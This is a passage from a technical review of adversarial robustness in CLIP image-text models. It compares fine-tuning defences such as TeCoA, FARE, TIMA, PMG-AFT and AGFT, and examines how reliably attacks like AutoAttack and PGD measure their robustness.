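Robust accuracy varied by almost eight points, although PGD may have been a weaker test of the high-temperature models if it used their training temperature. Expansion increases the typical distance between two anchors from about 0.69 to 1.27, so under the simple model above, the original anchors at T = 0.55 should behave much like the expanded ones at T = 1. The ablation does not test cross-entropy with the original anchors and a tuned temperature, which would show whether expansion does anything that changing the temperature could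 not.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that crowding may explain why TeCoA fails at large budgets. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet at 8/255 and tested them at that budget on ten other datasets. They reported that a ViT-B/32 averaged 19.9% accuracy with LAAT and 1.7% with TeCoA, but the two training recipes differ in more than the anchors. Schlarmann and colleagues used TeCoA with the original class embeddings to make a ViT-L/14 considerably more robust at 4/255, so crowded embeddings evidently do not prevent adversarial training from working at that budget.

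### Spreading the embeddings while keeping their meaning

Expansion may also lose information about how classes relate to one another. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TIMA*, compared the similarities between CIFAR-10 classes before and after it, and found that it disrupted relations such as those between cats and dogs or cars and trucks. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255 with each method and tested it on 14 datasets, including TinyImageNet itself. The averages under PGD are in percent:

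| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 67.76 | 8.37 | 6.57 |
| TeCoA | 53.81 | 28.00 | 8.35 |
| LAAT | 47.78 | 26.05 | 11.70 |
| TIMA | 59.31 | 32.69 | 21.65 |

LAAT's clean accuracy was six points below TeCoA's, and the gap was largest where classes differ in fine detail. On cat and dog breeds, LAAT scored 51.21% and TeCoA scored 75.33%.

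One possible cause is that expansion biases the classifier towards classes near the centre. Suppose one class is 28 degrees from the centre, another is 33 degrees from it, and an image has a similarity of 0.25 to the centre. The part of the score that comes from the centre favours the first class by 0.25 × (cos 28° − cos 33°) = 0.011. After expansion the angles are 72 and 85 degrees, and this advantage grows to 0.055, while the part that distinguishes the classes by direction only about doubles. The image encoder has to learn to correct for this bias class by class, which it cannot do for classes it never sees in training.

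TIMA (Text-Image Mutual Awareness) spreads the class embeddings by training instead of by a fixed rule. Its text loss has two parts:

L_text = Σⱼ Σ_{k≠j} 1/(1 + ‖t_j − t_k‖²) + KL(original predictions, new predictions)

The first part is large when two class embeddings are close, so minimising it pushes them apart. The second part penalises any difference between the classifier's predictions on clean images before and after the change, which limits how far a class can move from its neighbours.

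The image encoder trains with a margin. For classes that are easily confused, the loss in effect requires the true class to lead by

m (1 − t_y · t_k), with m = 0.10

Under this formula, a wrong class must trail the true class by 0.01 if their similarity is 0.9, and by 0.05 if it is 0.5. The formula therefore gives more similar classes a smaller margin, although Ma and colleagues describe it as larger.

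The margin accounts for most of TIMA's gain. On STL-10, at a perturbation size of 8/255, TeCoA scored 40.93%. Adding the text loss raised this to 48.97%, adding the margin instead raised it to 67.11%, and adding both raised it to 73.84%. On ImageNet, however, using both did worse than using the margin alone (10.21% against 12.77%). Adding only the text loss hardly changed clean accuracy on the four datasets tested, which supports the claim that embeddings can move apart without losing their meaning.

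The absolute figures at 8/255 are less reliable. Undefended CLIP scored 3.95% on pictures of food at 1/255 but 10.10% at 8/255. Every image allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher at the larger budget, and the attack must have missed many adversarial images. Undefended CLIP also kept 31.43% on STL-10 at 8/255, although Schlarmann and colleagues' attack reduced a larger model's accuracy on that dataset to zero at 2/255. TIMA's 21.65% could therefore fall considerably under a stronger attack.

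### Attacks on the text

In ordinary zero-shot classification, the user writes the class names and an attacker has no access to them. But search engines and image generators take text from outside, so an attacker can manipulate it. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) presents the first study of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP's text encoder.

Text has no equivalent of a tiny pixel change, so an attack's budget is the number of characters the attacker may insert, delete or replace. Replacing even one letter can change the meaning, as when "a photo of a cat" becomes "a photo of a bat", and a good encoder should embed those two prompts differently. During training, the attack therefore must not create new English words. Without this rule, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because the encoder learned to ignore differences between real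 words.

The method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), trains the text encoder to give a misspelt sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the correct one:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over S′ᵢ of ‖g(Sᵢ) − g_θ(S′ᵢ)‖²

Here g is the original text encoder, g_θ is the encoder being trained, and S′ᵢ is a version of sentence Sᵢ with one character changed. The attack finds S′ᵢ in two rounds. It first tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one with the highest loss. Because every sentence needs the same number of trials, the attack can process a whole batch at once. It took 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, while Charmer, a more thorough attack, took 118 seconds. Training with either gave almost the same robustness (59.8% and 60.2%).

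Abad Rocamora and colleagues then combined ordinary and robust encoders in a ViT-L/14. The image attack had a budget of 2/255. The text attack changed one character in a test called AG-News, where the model sorts news items by topic. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy in percent:

| Robust encoder | ImageNet, image attacked | AG-News, text attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 / 0.0 | 74.4 / 44.7 |
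| Image only | 74.7 / 47.6 | 78.7 / 44.5 |
| Text only | 73.4 / 0.0 | 73.9 / 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 / 46.0 | 78.0 / 63.2 |

Making the text or image encoder robust gave no protection against attacks on the other encoder's input. This is consistent with APT's failure on an undefended encoder.

LEAF has its most practical benefit in image search. On 1,000 queries from MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the original ViT-L/14 ranked the right image first for 49.1% of queries. An attack that changed two characters per query reduced this to 30.7%. When both the image and text encoders were robust, the figures were 48.7% before the attack and 40.2% after it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that change the image and the text together.

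### Words written in the picture

Text inside the image can also make CLIP fail. If someone sticks a handwritten label on an object, the model may classify the object as whatever the label names. Goh and colleagues discovered this in 2021, and researchers call it a typographic attack. It falls outside the definition of an adversarial image used so far, because the label changes a small area of the picture by more than a budget such as 4/255 allows. An attacker can make the label by hand, without gradients or access to the model.

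The attack does depend on matching images with texts, however. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes the weakness to CLIP's training on captions. Written words in a picture can bring the image vector closer to the text embedding of those words, and the classifier cannot distinguish similarity due to an object from similarity due to its written name. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests stickers on objects that a household robot handles, reports that researchers have traced the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of the image encoder, which pass information about written text into the final image vector. The weakness persists across model sizes.

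The same paper cites SCAM as the largest set of real-world typographic attacks. These attacks reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. Text added to images with software had much the same effect as real handwriting, so researchers can measure the problem without photographing handwritten labels.

*Dyslexify* lists several earlier defences, including fine-tuning the model, applying a learned projection to the embeddings, and switching off internal features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into separate parts. Another, Defense-Prefix, adds a learned vector to the text prompt. Changing the text may work better against written words in the image than against pixel attacks. A written word probably shifts the image vector in a fairly predictable direction, and class embeddings can be adjusted to give that direction less weight, whereas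 a PGD attack can shift the vector in a different direction for every image.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) instead trains a network on ImageNet, without labels, to find the components of the image encoder that process written text, and suppresses them during classification. It evaluates defences on three established test sets of 1,000, 171 and 110 images. On the smallest, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost four points, so a difference of a few points between two defences could easily be due to chance.

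## How robustness is measured

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a failed attack proves only that one particular search found nothing. If R is the share of images that have no misclassified version within the budget, and R̂ is the share that survived the attack, then

R ≤ R̂

Running more attacks, and counting an image as a failure if any of them succeeds, can only lower R̂ or leave it unchanged. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on R. Croce and Hein mention a handwritten-digit network with both a lower and an upper bound. Its makers proved that at least 93.32% of the test images are safe, and 93.96% withstood the strongest attack. Evaluations of CLIP usually give only the upper bound.

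An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and that bound can be very loose. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA to make it output sentences they had chosen. At 2/255, their attack succeeded every time with 10,000 iterations per image, but only 59.3% of the time with 500. The shorter attack alone would have suggested that the undefended encoder resists about 40% of attacks.

A single-step attack such as FGSM is weaker still. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, found that CLIP withstood FGSM better than XCiT-L12, a vision transformer trained for robustness. They wanted to use CLIP to judge whether altered images still showed the right object, and found the result partly reassuring. But iterative attacks reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to zero at a perturbation budget of 2/255, so it cannot outperform XCiT-L12 against them at that budget.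 FGSM follows a single gradient, which may no longer point in a useful direction at the edge of the budget.

### AutoAttack

Ordinary PGD requires the evaluator to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. They ran it on 49 published models with no random component and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

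Its main ingredient is Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size η. Each iteration takes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in some of the previous movement:

z = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

The step size starts at 2ε, so the attack first searches across the whole allowed region. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best image found. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a budget of 4/255, the first step size is 8/255, and if the algorithm halves it at each of the first three checkpoints, the step size is 1/255 after iteration 57.

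AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, which ignores the scale of the scores, for 100 iterations against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also against nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and watches the scores, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

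An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The reason for combining them is visible in Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks, attacked at about 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained one of them by standard adversarial training. The others come from Wang and Zhang (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020). The figures are robust accuracies in percent:

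| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The last network has no robustness, but cross-entropy APGD alone would have put its robust accuracy at 89%. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while the gradient-free attack was the most effective. Targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. AutoAttack is not tailored to particular defences, so a defence that acts during classification also needs to be tested with an adaptive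 attack.

### The shorter version used for CLIP

Most CLIP evaluations run only part of AutoAttack. Schlarmann and colleagues use its two APGD attacks, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss, for 100 iterations each on 1,000 images per dataset. On PCAM, a tissue dataset, they use only the cross-entropy attack because the DLR loss is undefined for two classes.

Leaving out FAB and Square Attack probably changes the measured robustness of an ordinary adversarially trained model only a little. On Mądry and colleagues' network, targeted DLR alone came within 0.24 points of the full set of attacks. The omission makes a larger difference for unusual defences, about 4 points for Wang and Zhang's network and up to 14 for Xiao and colleagues'.

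Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, use the same two losses and call the test AutoAttack, so a reader cannot tell from the name which attacks ran. One of their results suggests that the short version can miss many successful attacks. TGA-ZSR, which fine-tunes with text-guided attention, kept an average accuracy of 10.3% under this test at 4/255 but only 0.16% under a CW attack at the same budget. The two runs may have used different copies of the model, because its clean accuracy was 51.1% in one and 56.6% in the other. If the copies were the same, nearly all of the 10.3% was due to the weakness of the short test.

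Waseda and colleagues found attacks in single precision considerably stronger than attacks in half precision, so they ran everything in single precision.

### Tuning on one dataset, testing on many

Mao and colleagues introduced the standard protocol for measuring zero-shot robustness, which is to tune a model on one dataset and test it on many others. Schlarmann and colleagues tune on ImageNet and test on 13 other datasets. Waseda and colleagues also tune on ImageNet but test on 16. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* tests on 16 as well but tunes on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

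Compute requirements explain some of these choices. Waseda and colleagues took about ten hours to fine-tune a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with one A100 GPU, and about six days to fine-tune a ViT-L/14 with four of them. Testing also takes a lot of compute, which is why it uses only 1,000 images per dataset.

With a sample of 1,000 images, the standard error at a robust accuracy of 30% is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so two defences that differ by two points on one dataset may be equally good. Averaging over 13 datasets reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points. In Schlarmann and colleagues' main comparison at 4/255, FARE averages 32.4% and TeCoA 31.9%. FARE fine-tunes the encoder, without class labels, to give an attacked image the vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. Its lead of 0.5 points is about one standard error of the difference if the sampling errors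 of the two models are independent. A second training run would also give somewhat different numbers.

"Zero-shot" is used loosely here, because some test sets contain new pictures of many classes that the encoder already saw during fine-tuning. Two of the 13 test sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, consist of ImageNet classes in other styles. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 contain cats, dogs, ships and trucks, and OxfordPets has many dog breeds that are also ImageNet classes. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* counts ImageNet itself as a zero-shot test, although TinyImageNet's 200 classes all come from ImageNet.

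Regrouping Schlarmann and colleagues' results for the ViT-L/14 gives an idea of how much this matters. The first row averages six datasets whose classes largely overlap with ImageNet's (Caltech101, CIFAR-10, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, OxfordPets and STL-10). The second averages five with little overlap (cars, aircraft, flowers, textures and satellite images). Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255, in percent:

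| Test datasets | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Six with large overlap | 76.0 / 50.6 | 80.4 / 49.2 |
| Five with little overlap | 29.7 / 9.2 | 41.2 / 11.2 |

The average of about 32% therefore combines two very different situations. Much of the difference must come from something other than the class names TeCoA sees during tuning, because FARE sees no class names and shows the same pattern. The overlapping datasets have pictures that resemble ImageNet's, and most of them have coarse classes, which probably leaves larger margins. For a user who wants to classify aircraft, the aircraft figure is more useful than the average. It is 2.6% for FARE and 2.1% for TeCoA.

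### How far the settings move a result

Ten-step PGD at 1/255 is the mildest test in common use. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports that undefended CLIP's accuracy under this attack is 14.67% on Caltech101 and 2.70% on average over 16 datasets. The encoder is evidently a ViT-B/32, since its accuracies match those that Fu and Zhang give for that model. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a ViT-B/32 at the same budget with their two APGD attacks, which reduced its average accuracy to 0.3%. On the 11 datasets common to the PGD and APGD evaluations, average accuracy is 2.9% under PGD and can be no more than about 0.4% under APGD. A defence that scores 3% under ten-step PGD may be no more robust than undefended CLIP.

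Robust accuracy also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. In one test, Waseda and colleagues limited its Euclidean length to 128/255. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, that allows a change of about a third of an intensity level per value. Under this limit, FARE's robust accuracy averaged 43.6% and TeCoA's 39.5%. Under a CW attack that could change every value by up to four levels (4/255), the figures were 23.4% and 23.3%. As the limit shrinks towards zero, robust accuracy approaches clean accuracy, so a test with a small limit tends to favour the defence with higher clean accuracy.

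A perturbation budget also needs a unit, because software usually rescales pixel values before they enter the network. Zhang and colleagues, for example, divide them by about 0.225. If an evaluator applied a budget of 4/255 after this step, pixels in the original image could change by only about 0.9 of an intensity level instead of 4.

Image size raises a similar problem. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and CLIP takes images of 224 by 224. Waseda and colleagues enlarge all images to 224 by 224, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues evaluate CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 at their original size. An attacker who works on the small CIFAR image controls 3,072 values instead of 150,528, and each change becomes a block of seven by seven pixels after enlargement. Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks need a much larger budget, so such coarse changes probably do less damage. *CLIP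 is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports that preprocessing significantly affects how fine-tuned models perform on these three datasets.

The same weights can get different scores in different papers. Waseda and colleagues downloaded the ViT-L/14 versions of TeCoA and FARE and measured clean ImageNet accuracies of 69.3% and 64.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues, who trained these models, had reported 75.2% and 70.4%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap of six points is about four standard errors for a sample of 1,000. A difference in prompts is more likely, since Schlarmann and colleagues average over a set of templates, while Waseda and colleagues describe a single one. Robust accuracy at 4/255 differed less, going from 44.3% to 42.0% for TeCoA and from 33.3% to 33.2% for FARE.

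Then there is the question of how well the evaluator trained the competing methods. Mao and colleagues had trained TeCoA for ten passes over ImageNet with two PGD steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it for two passes with ten steps and a different optimiser, at the same budget of 1/255. These are the results for the ViT-B/32, in percent:

| TeCoA version | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 1/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
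|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.6 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 | 9.8 |
| Retrained | 70.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 | 9.6 |

The retrained model is far better on ImageNet and somewhat better on clean images from other datasets, but its zero-shot robustness did not improve. If a new method beats the original version on ImageNet by 15 points, the whole gain may therefore come from its training settings. The learning rate alone can change results by more than many published improvements. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised FARE's learning rate tenfold on the same encoder, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 14.8% to 20.2% on ImageNet and from 21.9% to 23.8% on other datasets, while clean accuracy on those other datasets fell by four points.

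### Averages and chance

An average across datasets can be misleading when clean accuracy on one of them is near chance. On PCAM, where guessing would score about 50%, undefended CLIP scores only slightly higher, and attacks still reduce its accuracy to zero.

Fine-tuned models behave very differently. In Waseda and colleagues' results, FARE scores exactly 48.0% on PCAM, both on clean images and under attack at 4/255. Most likely, it gives every image the same label, and 48.0% of the sample happens to have that label. Several other fine-tuned models in the paper also score exactly 48.0% on the clean images, which supports this explanation. An attack can't change the output of a classifier that always gives the same label, but such a classifier is useless, and its 48 points count as much in the average as 48 points on Caltech101. In Schlarmann and colleagues' comparison at 4/255, leaving out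 PCAM shrinks FARE's lead over TeCoA from 0.5 points to 0.1.

One possible correction is to divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives roughly the share of correct predictions that survive the attack. Zhang and colleagues use a ratio of this kind, with images altered by a generative model in place of a pixel budget. Applied to the ViT-L/14 at 4/255, it gives a different picture from robust accuracy:

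| Dataset | TeCoA, clean / robust (%) | Share kept | FARE, clean / robust (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 93.4 / 74.3 | 80% | 96.0 / 74.4 | 78% |
| Flowers102 | 38.4 / 12.4 | 32% | 58.1 / 12.5 | 22% |
| StanfordCars | 37.9 / 8.4 | 22% | 63.8 / 12.7 | 20% |
| PCAM | 50.0 / 44.0 | 88% | 50.0 / 50.2 | 100% |
| Average of 13 datasets | 54.2 / 31.9 | 59% | 61.1 / 32.4 | 53% |

(The figure of 50.2% can exceed 50.0% because the clean accuracies cover all images and the robust ones only 1,000.)

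TeCoA keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack than FARE does. But on Flowers102 both models classify the same number of attacked images correctly, and FARE's share is lower only because its clean accuracy is 20 points higher. Using the share kept also makes the PCAM problem worse, since a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score. The measure is useful for seeing how fragile a model's correct answers are, as with the car models, where about four in five are lost. For choosing a defence, it is more informative to compare both clean and robust accuracy, leaving datasets near chance out of the average.

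### Two tables that disagree

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports much higher robustness for TeCoA than for FARE, while Waseda and colleagues report slightly higher robustness for FARE. Both average over 16 datasets, 14 of which appear in both averages.

| | *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* | Waseda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, robust accuracy (%) | 26.5 | 21.8 |
| FARE, robust accuracy (%) | 20.0 | 22.4 |
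| Encoder | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
| Tuning data | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
| Attack during tuning | 1/255, 2 steps | 4/255, 10 steps |
| Attack in the test | 1/255, 10-step PGD | 4/255, APGD with two losses |
| TeCoA on PCAM (%) | 48.2 | 20.5 |
| FARE on PCAM (%) | 16.2 | 48.0 |

The two tables rank the models differently because of PCAM, which adds 2.0 points to TeCoA's lead in the first table and shifts the second by 1.7 points in FARE's favor. Without PCAM, TeCoA has the higher average in both tables, with 25.1% to FARE's 20.2% in the first and 21.8% to 20.7% in the second. This still leaves unexplained why TeCoA leads by about five points in the first table but only one in the second.

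The leads are still about five points and one point on the 13 datasets that remain in common, so the choice of datasets is not the reason.

The test budget does not explain the difference either. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* also reports a test at 4/255 on models tuned at 4/255, and TeCoA still leads, with 10.0% against 3.7%.

The remaining differences are the encoder and the tuning. Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments help separate their effects because they include the smaller encoder, a ViT-B/32, tuned on ImageNet with ten attack steps. With tuning and testing both at 1/255, as in the first table, TeCoA averages 38.2% and FARE 38.0%, so the five-point lead disappears with the same encoder size and budget. The contrast is sharper at 4/255, where FARE on a ViT-B/32 averages 21.9% when tuned on ImageNet with the stronger attack and 3.7% when tuned on TinyImageNet with the weaker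 one.

The main cause is therefore the tuning, and the TinyImageNet version harms FARE more than it harms TeCoA. The two set-ups differ in the number and size of the images, the attack steps and the learning rate, so the published results do not show which difference is responsible. The second table is more relevant for anyone able to tune on ImageNet. In that table, the two defences are about equally robust, and FARE's clean accuracy is seven points higher, at 50.3% against 43.3%.

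## Adversarial fine-tuning with class names

Adversarial training on one dataset can make CLIP robust on that dataset but greatly reduce its accuracy on others. To keep both robustness and zero-shot ability, Mao and colleagues proposed TeCoA (Text-guided Contrastive Adversarial training) in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. TeCoA uses the class names of the tuning dataset in its loss. Most later methods keep this loss or a close variant, and add something to stop the encoder from drifting from what it learned in pre-training.

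### Matching attacked images to class texts

Ordinary adversarial training treats labels as numbers. It adds an output layer with one row per class on top of the image encoder, and training can rearrange the image vectors in any way that works with this layer. The text encoder is not used, so the image vectors lose their connection to the text vectors, and a zero-shot classifier can classify images only by comparing the two. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for CLIP, gives this as the reason zero-shot accuracy collapses.

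TeCoA uses the text vectors themselves as the output layer. It computes a class embedding wₖ for each class name once and leaves the text encoder fixed. For every batch of N labelled images, PGD then looks for perturbations δᵢ that raise the following loss, and an update to the image encoder's weights θ lowers the same loss on the attacked images:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) · w_yᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) · wₖ / T) ]

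Suppose an attacked photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.24 to "dog" and 0.27 to "cat", the only two classes. At T = 0.01, the probability of "dog" is 0.047 and the loss is 3.05. If training changes the similarities to 0.27 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", the probability of "dog" rises to 0.881 and the loss falls to 0.13. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier whose last layer is frozen, although its name contains "contrastive".

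Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy over the original CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. They trained with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, and Li, Zhang and colleagues object that the method had been shown to work only for extremely small perturbations. At that budget, the gain persisted when Schlarmann and colleagues ran a stronger test on the released ViT-B/32 model.

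Mao and colleagues also compared fine-tuning the image encoder with freezing it and learning a visual prompt, a set of values added to the input. Visual prompts worked better when the loss contained no text, and fine-tuning worked better when it did. This is probably because a prompt can change the encoder's output only a little, which limits both the damage from a loss without text and how much the model can learn from one that includes it.

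TeCoA can work much better with fine-tuning than with visual prompts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, applied it both ways to a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet and tested the results on 16 datasets at a perturbation size of 1/255. Fine-tuning gave 46.99% clean and 26.96% robust accuracy, while visual prompts gave 28.50% and 18.27%. The undefended model scored 59.98% and 17.38%, so the prompts cut clean accuracy by more than half and raised robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

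### Why the encoder overfits to the tuning classes

TeCoA causes forgetting despite its use of text. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on unmodified TinyImageNet images raised accuracy on TinyImageNet from 56.03% to 58.59% and lowered the average over all 16 datasets from 59.98% to 54.76%. TeCoA lowered the average by 13 points and reduced clean accuracy on satellite images from 50.84% to 18.88%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that the weights moved further from their original values in adversarial fine-tuning than in ordinary fine-tuning.

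The loss explains much of this. If training moves an image vector u by a small amount d, the score of class k relative to the true class y changes by

d · (wₖ − w_y) / T

Any d at right angles to all these differences leaves the loss unchanged. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so their embeddings differ in at most 199 independent directions. The shared space of the ViT-B/32 has 512 dimensions, so the loss leaves more than 300 of them unconstrained.

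A new task may depend on those dimensions. If the text embeddings for two aircraft models differ by a vector b, the classifier chooses between them by the sign of u · b. When b lies outside the directions that separate the TinyImageNet classes, fine-tuning can change u · b without increasing the loss. The attacks used in training also can't increase the loss by moving u along b, so they don't train the encoder to resist movement in that direction.

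ImageNet has 1,000 classes, enough to span all 512 dimensions, but this only partly solves the problem. At T = 0.01, the gradient for an image depends almost entirely on the few classes most similar to it. Images that are similar to other classes constrain the rest of the space, but only weakly.

LAAT and TIMA address this by changing the class embeddings or the margins between them. The methods below leave the class embeddings unchanged and keep some part of the original model's behaviour fixed while training the encoder.

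### Holding the predictions constant

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method, PMG-AFT (Pre-trained Model Guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning), keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder and compares its predictions with those of the encoder in training. Write p_θ for the class probabilities from the encoder in training and p₀ for those from the frozen copy. The loss is

L = L_robust + α L_general + β L_clean

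- L_robust is TeCoA's cross-entropy on the attacked image.
- L_general = KL( p_θ(x + δ) ‖ p₀(x + δ) ) keeps the predictions on the attacked image close to those of the original model on the same attacked image.
- L_clean = KL( p_θ(x + δ) ‖ p_θ(x) ) keeps the predictions on the attacked image close to those on the clean one, both from the encoder in training.

With α = β = 1, average robust accuracy over the 16 datasets was 4.99 points higher than TeCoA's, and clean accuracy was 8.72 points higher. An ablation shows where the gains come from:

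| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L_robust only (TeCoA) | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| With L_general | 58.28 | 28.44 |
| With L_general and L_clean | 55.72 | 32.04 |

The comparison with the original model adds 11 points of clean accuracy but only 1.5 points of robust accuracy. Most of the gain in robustness comes from L_clean, which doesn't involve the original model. Replacing the KL divergence between predictions with a Euclidean distance between image features reduced clean accuracy to 38.32% and robust accuracy to 22.90%.

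PGD-10 was a weak test here, since undefended CLIP classified 51.61% of the PCAM tissue images correctly under PGD-10 but only 0.16% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT's advantage over TeCoA grew under AutoAttack, with average robust accuracy of 17.91% for PMG-AFT and 10.33% for TeCoA. The clean results appear to contain a copying error, because each method's clean accuracy on PCAM is identical to its clean accuracy on StanfordCars and lower than its accuracy on PCAM under attack. Leaving out PCAM changes the gain in clean accuracy only from 8.7 to 8.6 points.

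Other groups have had mixed results with PMG-AFT. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* also tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and found that PMG-AFT's zero-shot robustness was 1.5 points higher than TeCoA's, but its clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower. The gain in clean accuracy therefore seems to depend on training details such as the learning rate.

### Holding attention constant

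TGA-ZSR compares maps of where the evidence for a class lies in an image, instead of comparing predictions. A vision transformer produces a vector for each patch of the image, and the similarity of each vector to the class text gives the map. An attack shifts this map, for example from a dog to the grass beside it. TGA-ZSR adds one penalty that corrects the map of the attacked image and another that keeps the tuned model's maps close to those of the original model. It needs patch vectors, so it doesn't work with CLIP's ResNet encoders.

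TGA-ZSR's maps still depend on the names of the tuning classes, and the method can overfit to them. In *AGFT*, Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) used several methods to tune a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 1/255. Under 20-step PGD, TGA-ZSR scored 52.80% on ImageNet, 11.5 points higher than TeCoA, but its average on 13 other datasets (excluding PCAM) was only half a point higher. Its clean accuracy was 7.5 points higher than TeCoA's on ImageNet and 2.2 points lower on the other 13.

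TGA-ZSR compares more favorably with TeCoA when both are tuned on TinyImageNet, the dataset TGA-ZSR was designed for. Waseda and colleagues point out that the same set-up performs worse on ImageNet. The ranking of methods tuned on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to their ranking when tuned on the other.

### Replacing labels with soft predictions

AGFT (Alignment-Guided Fine-Tuning), Cui and colleagues' own method, drops the labels. A label tells the encoder that a picture shows a husky and treats a wolf and a teapot as equally wrong. The original CLIP gives the wolf a higher probability than the teapot, and this ordering carries information about how classes relate to one another. AGFT uses these probabilities as the target for the attacked image:

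L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ p̃ₖ(xᵢ) log p_θ,ₖ(xᵢ + δᵢ)

where p̃(x) is the original model's prediction for the clean image, computed at temperature T/γ with γ between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes the target less confident. Cui and colleagues argue that the encoder should copy the original model's ordering of the classes but not its confidence, because that confidence may not suit a robust encoder.

The method uses T = 1/180 and γ = 0.4, so the target temperature is T/γ = 1/72. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 to three classes. CLIP's temperature of 0.01 gives probabilities of 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%, and the target temperature gives 89.4%, 10.3% and 0.3%. The encoder being trained uses T = 1/180, so to match the target probabilities it has to shrink the differences between the similarities to 0.4 times their original size. The gaps between the first class and the other two go from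 0.03 and 0.08 to 0.012 and 0.032.

Cui and colleagues' measurements agree with this calculation. On clean images, the highest similarity exceeds the average by 0.075 in the original CLIP and by 0.029 in the AGFT model, or 0.39 times as much.

Most of AGFT's improvement over TeCoA comes from dropping the labels rather than adjusting the temperature. With γ = 1 and CLIP's usual temperature, AGFT reached 60.97% clean and 45.07% robust accuracy, compared with TeCoA's 56.93% and 38.51%. Tuning the two temperatures raised AGFT's accuracy to 61.35% and 46.57%. The original model's top five classes also overlapped more with AGFT's than with TeCoA's (62% and 48% on clean images).

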